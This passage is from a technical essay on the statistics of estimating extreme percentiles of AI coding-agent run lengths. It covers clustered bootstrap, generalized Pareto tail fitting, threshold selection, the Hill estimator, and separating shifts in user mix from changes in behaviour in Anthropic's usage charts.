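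Lu and Oh (2026), in *CAQ*, tested the effect of ignoring the grouping of events by user. They simulated users with 5 to 15 events each and estimated the 90th percentile as the data accumulated. A simulation counted as a failure if its interval ever missed the true value, and the target failure rate was 5%. A method that treated events as independent failed in 10% of simulations when the correlation within users was 0.5 and in 45% when it was 0.9. With a heavier-tailed distribution and a correlation of 0.5, it failed in 22%. Their own method, which estimates the variance between users, kept the failure rate below 4%. The 90th percentile is much easier to estimate than the 99.9th, so these failure rates may understate the problem for the longest agent runs.

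### Resampling users

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the original one. Because turns are grouped by user, the analyst draws whole users. From a log with 10,000 users, the analyst picks 10,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes every turn of each user picked. The analyst calculates the 99.9th percentile of the new dataset, repeats this at least a thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

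Resampling individual turns instead of developers would give a much narrower interval. In the *TraceLab* illustration, a resample of individual requests would nearly always contain about 15 long ones from the heaviest developer. A resample of the 43 developers would omit that developer 36% of the time, and the percentile would then fall by about 30%. The wider interval correctly reflects how much the result depends on one developer.

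Resampling users still works poorly when there are few of them. Deng and colleagues simulated the 95th percentile of a heavy-tailed measure with up to ten records per user. With 10,000 users, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 94.6% of the time. With 100 users, that fell to 85.5%, compared with 92% for intervals based on adjusted ranks. *TraceLab* has only 43 users. Only 0.1% of records lie above a 99.9th percentile, compared with 5% above a 95th, so a bootstrap interval for *TraceLab*'s 99.9th percentile would probably be too narrow.

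Users can also resemble one another. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, studied Facebook data in which many people responded to the same ads, search results or news stories. They found that this dependence could leave substantial variance even in experiments with millions of subjects, and that an accurate error rate sometimes required resampling both users and items. Developers at one company may similarly share a slow test suite, so a hundred of them could have long turns for the same reason. If the log covers enough companies, the analyst should resample companies.

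### Clusters in time

Long turns may also cluster in time, for instance when a developer spends an afternoon rerunning the same slow build. Extreme value theory measures this clustering with the extremal index, θ, whose reciprocal is the average cluster size. It is 1 for independent records and 1/m for records that repeat m times. Suppose a log contains on average three turns above a high threshold. If they occur independently, the chance that a log contains none is e^(−3), or 5%. If they always arrive in threes, the chance is e^(−1), or 37%. In general, it is e^(−θτ), where τ is the average number of turns above the threshold.

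The traditional way to estimate cluster size is to choose a gap, treat exceedances separated by at least that many records below the threshold as different clusters, and count the clusters. The estimate depends on the gap chosen. *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes*, a set of teaching notes, applies a gap of ten to squared financial returns and groups 429 exceedances into 134 clusters, which gives a θ of 0.31.

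Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, removed that arbitrary choice by estimating θ first, from the times between exceedances. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives their formula as computer code:

θ = 2(Σ(Tᵢ − 1))² ÷ (N Σ(Tᵢ − 1)(Tᵢ − 2))

Each Tᵢ is the distance from one exceedance to the next, and N is the number of distances. Back-to-back exceedances are a distance of one apart, so they add nothing to either sum but still count towards N. If clusters consist of back-to-back exceedances and occur at random times, the formula gives roughly the fraction of distances that are between clusters. For 100 clusters of three exceedances, that is 99 of the 299 distances, or about a third. The estimate then determines how to divide the exceedances into clusters, and a bootstrap measures the uncertainty.

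Declustering usually means keeping only the largest value in each cluster. *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (Drees, 2007) recommends it for short, clearly separate events such as storms at sea, where each storm supplies one maximum wave height. It wastes data when clusters are long or overlap. It can also fail to remove the dependence, as *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (Kiriliouk and Zhou, 2024) found for large daily losses on the S&P 500 share index. These losses had a θ of about 0.2, meaning clusters of around five. After declustering that required a trading month between extreme days and kept 1,155 of 15,605 observations, θ was still only 0.44.

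Agent logs are probably more like share prices than storms, because a developer who runs overnight jobs may do so for months. Declustering, which removes all but one long turn from each cluster, also lowers the 99.9th percentile because the short turns remain. An analyst who wants the percentile of all turns should keep every turn and correct the standard error.

*Time-Varying Tails* (2026) shows that in a standard model of persistent series, stronger dependence between successive values increases the variance of the estimated ξ without changing ξ itself. For a series in which each value is 90% of the previous one plus an independent shock, a formula from Drees implies that the variance is about 15 times what it would be for independent data when ξ is 0.8.

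### What a seven-day average does to a chart

The seven-day rolling average in Anthropic's chart removes differences between weekdays and weekends, but it makes the line look more precise than it is.

A seven-day average reduces visible daily movement more than it reduces sampling error. Suppose each daily percentile has an independent error of 10%. The unsmoothed line would typically move by about 14% from one day to the next. Consecutive seven-day averages share six of their seven days, so the smoothed line would move by only 2%, but each average would still have an error of 3.8%. The roughly 100 daily points between late September and early January contain only 14 non-overlapping weeks.

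Heavy users who return every day make averaging even less effective, because they push all seven daily values in the same direction. But they also make comparisons between consecutive weeks more precise. If two weekly percentiles each have an error of 8%, their difference has an error of 11% when the weeks are independent, but only 5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Deng and colleagues warn against estimating this correlation only from users who appear in both weeks, because active users are overrepresented among them.

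Anthropic does not publish the number of turns behind each point, and the caption to its run-length chart mentions no confidence interval. If each week had a million turns and a design effect of ten, the rise from 25 minutes to 45 would be about five times the standard error of the difference on a logarithmic scale, even if the weeks were independent. Under those assumptions, chance probably would not explain the rise, but it could easily explain a fall from 45 minutes to 42, which is about 7%.

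The averaging also spreads a sudden jump over a week. A ten-minute jump at a model release would appear as a climb of about 1.4 minutes a day, which would still look steep on a chart covering three months. A jump of two or three minutes would be hard to see. The smooth curve is therefore reasonable evidence against a large, immediate effect of new models, but not against small or gradual effects.

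Recalculating an interval as data arrive makes it more likely to miss the true value at some point. In Lu and Oh's simulations, an ordinary 95% interval did so in 32% of runs, even without any grouping by user. A team that checks a dashboard every morning will eventually see an apparent change unless its intervals allow for the number of checks.

### When to read the percentile directly

A standard error of 10% with ξ = 0.8 requires 64 independent turns above the percentile. With a design effect of ten, it requires 640, or 640,000 turns in total for the 99.9th percentile. A provider with that many turns a week can read the percentile directly from its logs without modeling the tail. The same precision at the 99.99th percentile would take 6.4 million turns.

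Subdividing the data quickly removes this advantage. If the provider splits a million turns equally among 50 combinations of model and task, each combination has 20 turns above its 99.9th percentile and an error of 18% before any correction for heavy users. A customer with 10,000 turns a week would need 64 weeks to collect 640,000, and its developers' habits would probably change in that time. Most of the added turns would also come from the same people, so the design effect would grow.

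The analyst has to extrapolate to estimate percentiles beyond the range of the data. *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles* (2013) explains that sorted records can reliably estimate a percentile with many observations above it, but that estimates near or beyond the largest observation depend on the tail having a regular shape. For a power law, the usual method starts from a well-measured percentile and multiplies it by r^ξ, where r is how many times rarer it is for an observation to exceed the target percentile than the starting one. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) attributes this method to Weissman.

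*TraceLab*'s log contains only about 39,000 requests, so the length that one request in 100,000 would exceed has to be extrapolated. The extrapolation can start from the 99th percentile of 43.9 minutes, which requests exceed a thousand times as often. With ξ = 0.8, the estimate is 43.9 × 1,000^0.8 minutes, or nearly eight days. With the 0.54 implied by Jellyfish's percentiles, it is about 30 hours.

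## Fitting the tail with the generalized Pareto distribution

The two estimates for *TraceLab*'s rarest requests, nearly eight days and about 30 hours, assume that the longest requests follow an exact power law. The peaks-over-threshold method assumes less. An analyst chooses a high threshold, fits a distribution only to the amounts by which records exceed that threshold, and uses the fitted curve to estimate percentiles further out. Statisticians usually fit the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), because of a theorem that Balkema and de Haan proved in 1974 and Pickands in 1975.

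### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose X is the length of a run and x_F is the longest length possible, which may be infinite. For runs that pass a threshold u, let F_u(y) be the probability that the excess, X − u, is at most y. Under the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, there is a fixed number ξ, and for each threshold a positive scale σ, such that

largest gap over all y between F_u(y) and G(y) → 0 as u → x_F

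where G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

G is the GPD. As the threshold rises, the true distribution of the excesses approaches a GPD, whatever the distribution looks like below the threshold. So the thousands of turns that last under a minute don't affect the shape of the fitted tail.

The theorem requires that the length of the longest of n independent runs can be shifted and rescaled so that its distribution settles into a fixed shape as n grows. Statisticians then say that X belongs to the maximum domain of attraction of an extreme value distribution, the wording used in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026). Nearly all the continuous distributions in textbooks meet this condition. Distributions that fail it include those with tails that keep oscillating, those with tails too heavy for any power law to describe, and some distributions of whole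 numbers.

The theorem describes a single distribution, so it holds whether or not turns are independent. But estimating the tail from a log requires either independent turns or a correction for dependence, and behaviour must stay the same over the period the log covers.

The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold has to be. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, fitted GPDs to very large simulated samples from a standard lognormal distribution, for which the limiting ξ is 0. The fitted ξ was 0.28 for excesses over the 80th percentile and 0.22 for excesses over the 99th. Estimates of the 99.9th percentile using these fitted values were within 3% of the truth, while those using the limiting value of 0 were between 13% and 50% too low. A fitted ξ is best understood as a description of the tail near the data, which may hold for a factor of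 ten or so beyond it and then gradually fail.

### Three kinds of tail

The scale σ has the same units as the data, such as minutes, and sets the typical size of an excess. The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly long excesses become rare:

- If ξ is negative, the tail has a finite upper limit at u − σ/ξ. A product that stops every run after an hour has a tail of this kind.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes G(y) = 1 − e^(−y/σ), and the excesses are exponential. A run that has passed the threshold is equally likely to end in each further minute, however long it has already lasted.
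- If ξ is positive, the tail approaches a power law. The longer a run has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

The variance of the excesses is infinite if ξ is 0.5 or more, and the mean is also infinite if ξ is 1 or more.

To estimate a percentile, the analyst combines the fitted excesses with the share of records that pass the threshold, ζ_u. The probability that a run lasts longer than x is ζ_u(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for x gives

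x_p = u + (σ/ξ)[((1 − p)/ζ_u)^(−ξ) − 1]

Here x_p is the run length that a share p of runs do not exceed, so p is 0.999 for the 99.9th percentile. The formula applies only above the threshold, where 1 − p is smaller than ζ_u. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes x_p = u + σ ln(ζ_u/(1 − p)).

Suppose that 200 of 100,000 turns last longer than 15 minutes, so ζ_u is 0.002, and that σ is 12 minutes. The table shows the estimates for three values of ξ.

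| ξ | 99.9th percentile | 99.99th percentile | 99.999th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 23 min | 42 min | 54 min |
| 0 | 23 min | 51 min | 79 min |
| 0.5 | 25 min | 98 min | 330 min |

The choice of the shape parameter ξ hardly affects the estimated turn length at the 99.9th percentile, which has 100 turns above it, but changes it by a factor of six at the 99.999th, which has one. With ξ at −0.2, the fitted distribution has an upper limit of 75 minutes.

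### Fitting and checking

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to estimate σ and ξ. For k excesses y₁ to y_k, a computer searches for the values that maximize

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

This is the logarithm of the probability density that the GPD assigns to the observed excesses. It applies to finished runs, and censored ones need the adjustment described earlier. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k. If the 200 turns in the example are independent and the estimate of ξ is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.11 and the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.71. With σ held at 12 minutes, the 99.999th percentile then ranges from under three hours to 12 hours. The real interval would be somewhat narrower, because samples that give a high ξ tend to give a low σ.

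Matching the mean and variance of the excesses is a poor choice for agent logs, although it is simpler, because its estimate of ξ, ½(1 − mean²/variance), is always below 0.5. If the true ξ were 0.8, the estimate would be too low in every sample, however large. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use this estimator because it is easy to differentiate when training a neural network, and they restrict their method to tails with ξ below 0.5.

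Three plots help check the fit. They rely on threshold stability, which means that if excesses over u follow a GPD, then excesses over any higher threshold v follow one too, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u).

The mean-excess plot shows the average excess over v for a range of values of v. Under a GPD with ξ below 1, this average is

(σ + ξ(v − u)) ÷ (1 − ξ)

The plot should therefore become a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), which is flat for an exponential tail and rises for a heavy one. In a pure power law with ξ = 0.8, a turn that has already lasted 30 minutes continues for another two hours on average, although half of such turns end within another 22 minutes. A few very long turns produce that average, so the right-hand side of the plot will be erratic in any real sample. If ξ is 1 or more, the true average is infinite and the plot does not converge to a line. These problems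 make it the least useful of the three plots for agent run times.

A parameter-stability plot shows the estimate of ξ, with its confidence interval, at each candidate threshold. Above a suitable threshold, the estimates should stay level apart from chance variation. They can look steadier than they are because neighbouring estimates share most of their data.

A quantile plot pairs each sorted excess with the value that the fitted GPD predicts for that rank. Points close to the diagonal indicate a good fit. The last few points deserve the most attention, since the fitted GPD can match hundreds of moderate excesses and still miss the longest ones. They are also the noisiest, so the plot should include a band showing how far they would move by chance.

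### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces the bias from including runs that don't follow the tail's distribution, but it leaves fewer runs to fit. *TraceLab* has about 3,900 requests above its 90th percentile, 390 above its 99th and 39 above its 99.9th. If requests were independent and ξ were 0.8, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.03, 0.09 and 0.29 at these three thresholds. A design effect of ten, like the one used earlier for heavy users, would roughly triple each standard error.

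*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) shows how unreliable predictions from a very small tail can be. Differential fuzzing is automated software testing that searches for pairs of inputs that make a program behave as differently as possible. In one example, 13 of the first 3,226 test results exceeded the threshold, and the researchers fitted an exponential tail to them. The model predicted that the largest difference in the next 1,000 tests would be about 43, with an interval of 36 to 50. The actual figure was 84. Over 20,000 tests, the interval of 48 to 99 included the observed maximum of 96. A fuzzer is designed to find larger differences as it runs, so part of the error probably came from the process changing over time. The exponential model also excluded a heavy tail by assumption.

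Lowering the threshold to get more data can completely change the estimated shape of the tail. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, discuss 154 measurements of high flow on the River Nidd in England. The estimate of ξ is about −0.5 at high thresholds, which implies a firm upper limit, but about 0.5 at low thresholds, which implies a very heavy tail.

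Murphy and colleagues developed an automatic method meant to balance the two errors. For each candidate threshold, it repeatedly resamples the excesses, fits a GPD to each resample, and measures the average distance between the fitted and resampled percentiles. It then picks the threshold with the smallest average distance. Resampling penalizes high thresholds because a GPD fitted to very few excesses varies a lot from one resample to the next.

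They also found that confidence intervals are too narrow when the analyst chooses a threshold from the data and then treats it as fixed. To correct this, they repeat the choice of threshold within a second layer of resampling, so that the interval includes the uncertainty about where the tail begins. For agent logs, both layers should resample whole users, as in any other bootstrap of these data.

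Other automatic methods test whether the excesses over each threshold are consistent with a GPD. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use a sequence of these tests, and if no threshold passes, their program instead averages the worst observed outcomes. They warn that passing doesn't prove that the excesses follow a GPD. Small samples often pass because the test has little power. In a log with millions of turns, the test may reject a fit whose errors are too small to matter.

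Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures and compared many of them in simulations with samples of about 2,000 records. No method was best for every distribution, and many automatic methods chose the lowest threshold available, usually the 80th percentile. Using the true value, they also calculated which threshold would have given the most accurate estimate of the 99.9th percentile. It usually lay between the 87th and 90th percentiles. That range suits samples of 2,000, but as a log grows, the analyst should use more exceedances and a smaller share of the data.

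They then applied the methods to summer rainfall in Padua. Among the methods that fit a full GPD, thresholds ranged from 14 to 53 millimetres and estimates of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24, but estimates of the daily rainfall expected once in 100 years ranged only from 108 to 125 millimetres. Estimates of ξ and σ can therefore change considerably with little effect on the percentile calculated from them. This is reassuring for moderate extrapolation, although rainfall has a much lighter tail than agent run times seem to have. Maximum likelihood performed worse in their simulations once ξ reached 0.5.

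They conclude that there is no correct threshold, because most distributions change gradually from their main body to their tail. An analyst can still report the estimates from several reasonable thresholds. If the 99.99th percentile is three hours at one threshold and 12 hours at the next, readers need to see both estimates.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by setting the threshold at the average cost of a simulated agent's behaviour. The resulting GPD fits the paper's cost data better than a normal curve does, but a normal curve is easy to beat on skewed data. In *TraceLab*, the average response time of 4.3 minutes is below the 90th percentile, so using it as the threshold would include a lot of ordinary work in the tail.

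### The Hill estimator

If the analyst is willing to assume a power-law tail, there is a simpler way to estimate ξ. Sort the records, take the k largest, and average the logarithms of their ratios to the next largest record:

ξ = (1/k) Σ ln(Xᵢ ÷ threshold)

This is the Hill estimator, published in 1975. The value of 0.97 for ten made-up runs in the discussion of cut-offs came from the same formula, with a fixed threshold of 10 minutes. Using the Hill estimate in the power-law extrapolation described earlier gives an estimate of any higher percentile.

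The Hill estimator has a standard error of ξ/√k, compared with (1 + ξ)/√k for maximum likelihood. At ξ = 0.8, that is less than half as large, but the Hill estimator requires stronger assumptions. Its estimate is always positive, even if the true tail has an upper limit. The estimate also depends on when timing starts. Adding five minutes of waiting to every run would leave the GPD's ξ unchanged but lower the Hill estimate, because the ratios between run lengths would shrink.

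In the Padua data, different rules for choosing k, nearly all paired with the Hill estimator, gave 100-year rainfall estimates from 48 to 348 millimetres, a far wider range than the full GPD produced. Belzile and Davison found that the Hill estimator performs poorly when ξ is small but very well when the tail is very heavy, so it may suit agent run times better than rainfall.

Plotting the estimate against k can help analysts choose k, but the line is often so jagged that they disagree about where it becomes stable. Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova (2019), in *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis*, offer two methods that choose k without any settings from the user. The first measures how far the gaps between the logarithms of the sorted records depart from the exponential distribution that a power law would produce. The second estimates the Hill estimator's total error,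 from both bias and chance, as a smooth function of k. Belzile and Davison's simulations support the second method for heavy tails.

### Whole-number action counts

The GPD is continuous, but tool calls come in whole numbers. If an agent has a 10% chance of finishing after each call, a typical excess is about ten calls at any threshold. A step of one call never becomes small relative to the excesses, so the condition of the theorem fails. In a heavy tail, typical excesses grow with the threshold, and a step of one call eventually becomes negligible.

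*Discrete Extremes* (2017) proposes a discrete version of the GPD for such data. It gives each whole number the probability that the continuous GPD assigns to the interval from that number to the next. With ξ = 0, this gives exactly the distribution for the constant-chance agent. *An extended generalized Pareto regression model for count data* (2022) adds a parameter that lets the curve bend near the threshold, so the analyst can use a lower threshold. This helps when many records have the same value.

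For power laws, *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) recommends subtracting half a unit from the threshold before taking logarithms. Without this correction, the formula gave a ξ of 0.29 on 10,000 simulated whole numbers starting at 1, when the true value was 0.67. The correction is accurate to about 1% if the threshold is six or more.

The threshold is much higher in agent logs. At *TraceLab*'s 90th percentile of 30 tool calls per request, the correction would raise the Hill estimate by 0.017, which is more than the standard error would be if requests were independent. At the 99th percentile of 113, it would add only 0.004, well below the standard error. Whole numbers cause more trouble for automatic threshold selection. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, rounding the data drastically changed the thresholds selected with one test, because the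 test compared rounded data with unrounded simulations. Run lengths rounded to whole minutes would cause the same problem.

### Lognormal or power law?

No published study appears to have fitted a GPD or any other tail model to run lengths in agent usage logs. *TraceLab* reports the average and selected percentiles but fits no curve to them. Those figures are enough to illustrate how much the choice of curve matters.

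A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. Lognormal distributions often arise when many factors multiply together, and task size, tool speed and the number of retries might combine this way. In *TraceLab*, the median response time is 38.3 seconds and the 90th percentile is 6.4 minutes (384 seconds). The 90th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median. If response times are lognormal, the standard deviation of their logarithm is therefore ln(384 ÷ 38.3) ÷ 1.28, or about 1.80. The 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations above the median, so the predicted value is 38.3 × e^(1.80 × 2.33) seconds, or about 42 minutes. The observed value was 43.9 minutes.

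The earlier ξ of 0.84 is log₁₀(43.9 ÷ 6.4), the value that makes a power law pass exactly through the 90th and 99th percentiles. A GPD with its threshold at the median can pass through all three published percentiles, with σ = 1.9 minutes and ξ = 0.74, but a threshold that low would be hard to justify in a real analysis.

| Curve | 99th percentile | 99.9th | 99.99th | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
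| Lognormal through the median and 90th | 42 min | 2.8 h | 8.6 h | 3.2 min |
| GPD through the median, 90th and 99th | 43.9 min | 4.2 h | 23 h | 4.1 min |
| Power law through the 90th and 99th | 43.9 min | 5.0 h | 34 h | 4.9 min |

The average for the power law assumes that requests below the 90th percentile follow the lognormal, and the average for the GPD assumes the same below the median. The three curves agree on the 99th percentile to within 5%, but at the 99.99th, the highest estimate is four times the lowest.

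The observed average was 4.3 minutes, which suggests a tail heavier than the lognormal's. But over about 39,000 requests, the gap between 3.2 and 4.3 minutes adds up to only about 700 hours. Four forgotten jobs that each ran for a week would account for nearly all of it.

Clauset and colleagues give a more systematic way to compare the two curves. They first choose the threshold above which the data best match a power law, which is the one that minimizes the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). Then they generate thousands of artificial datasets from the fitted power law, refit each one, and count how many are farther from their own fit than the real data are from theirs. If at most 10% are, they reject the power law. Finally, they compare the likelihood of the data under the power law and the lognormal, using a test that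 can be inconclusive.

The third step is necessary because a power law can pass the second and still be wrong. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values from a power law, an exponential and a lognormal whose logarithm had a standard deviation of 2, close to *TraceLab*'s 1.80. All three looked roughly straight on a plot with logarithmic axes, which analysts often treat as the sign of a power law. With only 100 values, the test usually could not reject the power law for any of them. They warn that curves that fit the data equally well can give enormously different estimates far beyond its range.

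*TraceLab*'s 39,000 requests may be enough to separate the candidate distributions if the analyst looks far enough into the tail. The Hill estimate is the same at every threshold for a power law, but for a lognormal it keeps falling as the threshold rises. The table shows what each fitted curve implies.

| Threshold | Requests above it | Hill estimate if lognormal | Hill estimate if power law | Standard error if independent |
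|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 3,900 | 0.85 | 0.84 | about 0.01 |
| 99th percentile | 390 | 0.61 | 0.84 | about 0.04 |
| 99.9th percentile | 39 | 0.50 | 0.84 | about 0.1 |

At the 90th percentile, the two are nearly indistinguishable. At the 99th, they differ by 0.23, which is at least five standard errors if the requests are independent. A design effect of ten would reduce that to about two, and the likelihood test of Clauset and colleagues would also overstate the evidence because it assumes independence too. The researchers have released the timestamps and pseudonymous user identifiers, so anyone could run this comparison and check it by resampling the 43 developers.

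The SWE-chat data suggest a heavier tail than a lognormal's. The median was about 20 seconds and the 90th percentile was under 90 seconds. A lognormal with those values would have a 99.9th percentile of about 12 minutes or less, but the observed figure was 55 minutes. However, the waits for users' answers described earlier could produce the same pattern even if the agent's own working times were lognormal.

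In logs from another kind of product, ξ can instead fall further into the tail. *The Price of Isolation* (2026), a study of A/B testing, includes tail plots of how people view and share stories on a live platform. The plot for views per story is a straight line, with ξ of about 0.67. For viewing time and other measures of engagement, the implied ξ falls from about 0.3 to about 0.15 further into the tail, much as it would for a lognormal. Two measures from the same product can therefore have different kinds of tail, so an analyst shouldn't assume that action counts behave like run times.

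### Tool time and infinite averages

In *TraceLab*, tool execution time has a much heavier tail than model generation time, the other part of response time. The same calculation between the 90th and 99th percentiles gives a local ξ of about 1.17 for tool execution and 0.57 for model generation.

A ξ above 1 would imply an infinite average if the power law continued forever. The average of any actual log would be finite, but it would tend to grow with the size of the log. With ξ = 1.17, ten times as many requests would typically raise the average tool time by about half, because the larger log would probably include a much longer request. A company could not use last month's average to budget computing time, and a single request could account for a large share of the total. The formula that Pérez Mendoza and Godin use for the average of the worst outcomes also requires ξ to be below 1.

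Tool time cannot have an infinite average, because machines restart and people eventually stop jobs that hang. The published percentiles also show that the power law must break down quite soon. Extending the power law for tool execution time gives a 99.9th percentile of 8.6 hours, but extending the one for total response time gives only 5.0 hours, even though a request can't spend longer running tools than it takes altogether. The two power laws cross at about the 99.5th percentile, so at least one of them must fail beyond that point.

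The tail of tool execution time already becomes much lighter within the published range. Its local ξ is about 3.8 between the median and the 90th percentile, because half of all requests use tools for 0.3 seconds or less, and it probably keeps falling below 1.17 further into the tail. A lognormal fitted to the median and 90th percentile overestimates the 99th percentile of both components. It gives more than five hours for tool execution, compared with the observed 34.4 minutes, and about 20 minutes for model generation, compared with 13.6. The lognormal's close match to total response time may therefore be partly a coincidence, and an analyst with the raw data would do better to fit the tails of slow tools and long model generation separately.

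### Related fits to simulated agents

The closest published fits come from experiments in which many language-model agents interact. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) fitted power laws to the sizes of events such as delegating work and revising earlier answers, with exponents from 2.16 to 2.71. If these exponents describe the probability density, as is usual, they correspond to values of ξ from 0.86 down to 0.58, a range that would include the value for *TraceLab*'s response times. The reported confidence intervals are narrow and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are small, but Clauset and colleagues showed that such a close fit doesn't rule out a lognormal. The fits also describe event sizes in a designed experiment, not how long people let agents work.

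*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared simulated users of a technology forum with real users of the site Voat. Each simulated agent had a limited number of actions. A power law with a cut-off fitted posts per agent better than a pure power law in all 30 simulation runs, as expected if agents were reaching their limit. Among the real users, only nine of 30 periods were consistent with a pure power law, and the most active 1% wrote about 30% of the posts, compared with 5% in the simulation. Coding agents that must stop after a set number of tool calls would probably show a similar cut-off, and the fitted ξ would then partly reflect that limit.

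## Telling a change in behaviour from a change in users

A GPD fitted to three months of turns describes a single tail, as if people had used agents in the same way throughout. The distribution of agent run lengths is almost certainly nonstationary, meaning that it changes over time, but it is hard to work out what caused the change.

Recorded run lengths can change for at least six reasons. New users arrive with different habits. Existing users change theirs, for example by handing over longer jobs. People bring different kinds of task. A new model works faster, or keeps going where the old one would have stopped for user input. The product changes, perhaps by splitting jobs among subagents. The company may also alter its logging, which changes the recorded lengths even if the real ones stay the same.

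A chart of the 99.9th percentile combines all six causes, and a rise from any of them would look the same. Only a change in existing users' habits clearly means that people are giving agents more independence.

### How the mix of users moves the percentile

Divide the users into groups. Let w_g be group g's share of all turns, and S_g(x) the share of that group's turns that last longer than x. The share of all turns that last longer than x is then a weighted sum:

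S(x) = Σ w_g S_g(x)

The 99.9th percentile is the x at which S(x) equals 0.001. It moves if a group's run lengths change, which alters S_g, or if the groups' shares change, which alters only the weights.

Suppose heavy users make 5% of all turns, including all the very long ones, and the lengths of their turns have a power-law tail with ξ = 0.8. At first, 2% of their turns, or 0.1% of all turns, last longer than 25 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes. If their share of turns then doubles to 10%, the percentile becomes the length that only 1% of their turns exceed. That length is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times the original 25 minutes, so the percentile rises to about 43.5 minutes even though no user's behaviour has changed. Halving the group's share would lower a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes to about 26.

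A change in users need not move the median. The developers in *TraceLab* had a far longer tail than Claude Code users in general but a similar median, so a product could gain many more people like them without a noticeable change in the typical turn.

The size of the effect depends on ξ and on how many of the long turns heavy users supply. With ξ at 0.54, the value implied by Jellyfish's percentiles, doubling the group's share raises the figure from 25 minutes to 36. If heavy users supply only 80% of the long turns and ξ is 0.8, the figure rises to about 40 minutes.

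An analyst cannot tell from run lengths alone which kind of change took place. If the heavy users had kept their 5% share and all their long turns had become 1.74 times as long, the percentile would also have risen to 43.5 minutes. In a power-law tail, the two changes give the same distribution of lengths throughout the tail. The analyst therefore needs to know who started each run, because more data on run lengths would not help.

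### What this implies for Anthropic's series

For a change in users alone to explain the rise in Anthropic's percentile from 25 minutes to 45, the heavy users' share of turns would have to multiply by 2.1 if ξ = 0.8, or by 3 if ξ = 0.54. Heavy users would have had to increase their number of turns much faster than everyone else combined, even though the user base was growing quickly and newcomers tend to make short turns. A change in mix is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but it could easily explain part of it. With ξ = 0.8, an increase of only a quarter in the heavy users' share would raise the percentile from 25 minutes to 30.

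Dilution by new users is more than large enough to explain the fall, so the question is why the fall was so small. New users had doubled the user base by mid-February. If they had made as many turns each as existing users, and none of those turns had been very long, the percentile would have dropped from 45 minutes to 26. Anthropic's figure is about 42 minutes, and a drop of that size requires the heavy users' share to fall by only 8%.

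The newcomers may have made few turns each, or started long runs almost as often as existing users did. Or existing users' runs may have kept getting longer. If their share of turns halved, their long turns would have had to lengthen by about 60% to hold the percentile at 42 minutes. In that case, the percentile fell slightly even though existing users' long turns became much longer.

Anthropic's *Economic Index report: Learning curves* (March 2026) gives some support to dilution. On Claude.ai, the company's chat product, growing sign-ups from around February brought more casual users, and the share of personal conversations rose from 35% in November to 42% in February. But Claude.ai is a different product from Claude Code, whose tail had already begun to decline in mid-January.

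### Whether a smooth rise rules out the models

The lack of jumps at model releases supports Anthropic's argument only if most users switch to a new model at about the same time. In a sample from February 5 to 12, 2026, Anthropic found that Opus, its most capable class of models, handled 51% of paid use on Claude.ai and 55% of computing tasks there. The share in Claude Code may differ, but a new Opus model directly affects only the people who choose Opus.

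Suppose two models are released seven weeks apart. Each immediately makes long turns 34% longer for anyone who adopts it, and adoption spreads evenly over the seven weeks after release. With ξ = 0.8 and a starting value of 25 minutes, the 99.9th percentile at intervals of three and a half weeks would be 25, 29, 34, 39 and 45 minutes. The models cause the entire rise, and each user's long turns lengthen abruptly on the day they adopt each release, but the chart is nearly a straight line even before any averaging.

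The faster users adopted a new model, the more strongly a smooth trend counts against a model effect. Anthropic's argument is fairly good if Claude Code moved most of its users to a new default model within days. The company could test it by aligning each user's turns to the day that user first ran the new model, instead of by calendar date. A jump in turn length would then be visible even if adoption took months. But users choose when to switch, and someone who switches at the start of a big project might have had longer turns with the old model too. Assigning upgrade dates at random would remove that problem.

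A visible jump could also come from a change in either behaviour or users. In Jellyfish Research's telemetry, the tail for Opus 4.7 spiked during early adoption, and early adopters are probably heavier users than average. If they had just moved their long jobs over from Opus 4.6, the tail for 4.6 should have shrunk. But it stayed between 70 and 100 minutes, which is mild evidence that the spike was more than a change in who was using which model, although that range is wide enough to hide a modest fall.

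### Evidence that the mix matters

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code measured how much work Claude Code did per prompt for different users. A classifier used each transcript to rate the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in typical novice sessions, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. A growing share of expert sessions would therefore raise action counts even if no individual user's behaviour changed.

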